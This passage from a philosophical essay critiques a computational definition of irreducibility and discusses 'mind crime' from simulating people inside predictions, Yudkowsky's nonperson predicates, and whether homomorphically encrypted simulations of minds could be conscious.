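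A more basic fault in Azadi's definition of irreducibility is that it excludes the long computations he needs it to cover. The definition uses conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the output from the input, and requires this length to be at least the running time minus a constant. But the process's own program already produces the output from the input. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the complexity can never be much more than 1,000 bits, even if the program runs for a trillion steps. Only processes whose running time stays below some fixed limit on almost all inputs can therefore meet the definition.

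We could conclude little about John even from a correct theorem of this kind, because he decides by breakfast, and a deadline makes the question decidable, as it does for Lloyd's deciders. Azadi's definition of autonomy is also purely computational, so a suitable program could satisfy it. Azadi denies that any AI system can have genuine autonomy, but he bases this on work by Johannes Jaeger, not on his own theorems.

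### People inside predictions

Step 2 of the original argument has a troubling consequence. If John is a structure and the computer in the safe had to contain that structure, the experimenters created a second John, locked him in the safe, and presumably ended him once they had their answer. If the John in the kitchen can be wronged, the second John may be able to be wronged too.

Yudkowsky raised the general problem in *Nonperson Predicates* (2008): an AI that tries to model the world around it may form models of people that are themselves people, though not necessarily the people being modeled. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "mind crime" for harm to minds inside a machine's own computations. The number of victims could be large, because a machine choosing between a thousand plans might simulate how a person would react to each plan, including the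 cruel ones.

Yudkowsky's proposed safeguard is a test that returns 1 for every program that is a person and either 0 or 1 for every program that is not. A result of 0 guarantees that the program is not a person, while a result of 1 leaves the question open. One can combine several such tests, since a 0 from any of them is enough to rule out a person. A test should easily return 0 for a model of a planet's orbit. It is harder to find one that also returns 0 for some programs complex enough to model human beings usefully. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, butnaru, adds that the test must not commit mind crime itself, since running a program to find out whether it contains a person may already be mind crime.

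Yudkowsky worries that an accurate model of a person may be a person. Computational sourcehood would make this problem worse. If the conjecture holds for people, an exact model must typically contain a copy of the person, and no better design could avoid this. If a copy of a person is also a person, the only safe course would be to make less exact predictions.

Several things limit this conclusion:

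- Most predictions are not exact. Lloyd's wife knew what he would order without running a copy of him, and the conjecture says nothing about good guesses.
- The conjecture allows exceptions for some inputs, so a machine might predict a particular breakfast without copying John.
- A reproduction has to contain only what affects the outputs. If John has a headache that never changes what he does, nothing guarantees that the copy has it too. The same could be true of suffering, which matters morally whether or not it affects breakfast.

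Sourcehood is not itself a sign of moral status. The storm may have it, yet nobody thinks that switching off a weather model harms the storm. Conversely, an animal in pain matters even if a simple rule predicts everything it does. The conjecture could at most show that exact reproductions of a mind that already matters also contain that mind.

Even that depends on whether simulating a mind creates one. A simulated storm makes nothing wet, and a simulated headache may likewise cause no pain. Functionalists reply that minds, unlike storms, consist in how their states are organised, which a copy preserves. Krumm and Müller's premise is functionalist about *agents*, so someone could accept it and still hold that consciousness requires a living brain. The computer in the safe would then contain John the agent, who remembers his wife and decides on the omelette but feels nothing. That position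 is consistent, though it makes the agent much less like the man who worried about whether his emotions mattered.

### Minds that nobody can read

Fully homomorphic encryption is a harder case for both sides. It allows a computer to process encrypted data without decrypting them, and Communications of the ACM dates the proof of concept to a 2009 paper by Craig Gentry. As a toy example, suppose a data owner multiplies every number by a secret 7, so 3 and 5 become 21 and 35. Someone who does not know the secret can add these to get 56, and the owner divides by 7 to get 8. Real schemes are far more secure and handle both addition and multiplication, which are enough to build any logic circuit.

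The mailing-list post *Fully Homomorphic Encryption* applies this to a brain. In its thought experiment, someone converts a brain simulation into additions and multiplications and gives an encrypted brain state to another person, who computes a year of brain activity and returns the result. The owner decrypts it and finds the brain as it would be a year later. The person who did the computing never learns any of the brain's thoughts. Unlike the encrypting machine *U′*, which briefly exposes each symbol, a homomorphic computation exposes nothing, and the key may be somewhere else or no longer exist.

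jessicata (2025), in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, argues that if digital computers can be conscious, so can their homomorphically encrypted versions. An observer who knew the complete physical state of such a computer could still not work out in any feasible time what the mind inside was thinking. jessicata infers that the mind in some sense exceeds physics, and that either mind exceeds reality or reality exceeds physics. J Bostock, who commented on the post, saw no reason to expect that someone who knows the physical state of a brain could efficiently compute its contents. This reply seems right as far as physics is concerned. Facts that are infeasible to extract may still be there, just as Bringsjord objected that a choice that is hard to predict need not be free.

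The abstract of *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated* (2020) draws the opposite lesson from a simplified form of the same technique. It claims that no algorithm can generate experiences like those of a particular human being, so uploading someone's mind to a computer would not in general produce a similar consciousness. jessicata's conditional is compatible with either conclusion, so encryption doesn't settle whether simulating a mind creates one. Someone who is sure that digital minds can be conscious can infer that encrypted ones can be too, while someone who finds conscious ciphertext absurd can infer that digital minds are not conscious.

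Encryption could also protect digital people from whoever runs the computer, as the forum post *Secure homes for digital people* proposes. One strong technique hides a program's workings as well as its data, but the post estimates that it would slow the program by a factor closer to ten billion than to ten. The post suggests that homomorphic encryption could be much faster. But without the key, Yudkowsky's test could not distinguish an encrypted person from an encrypted weather model of the same size, so it would have to return 1 for both.
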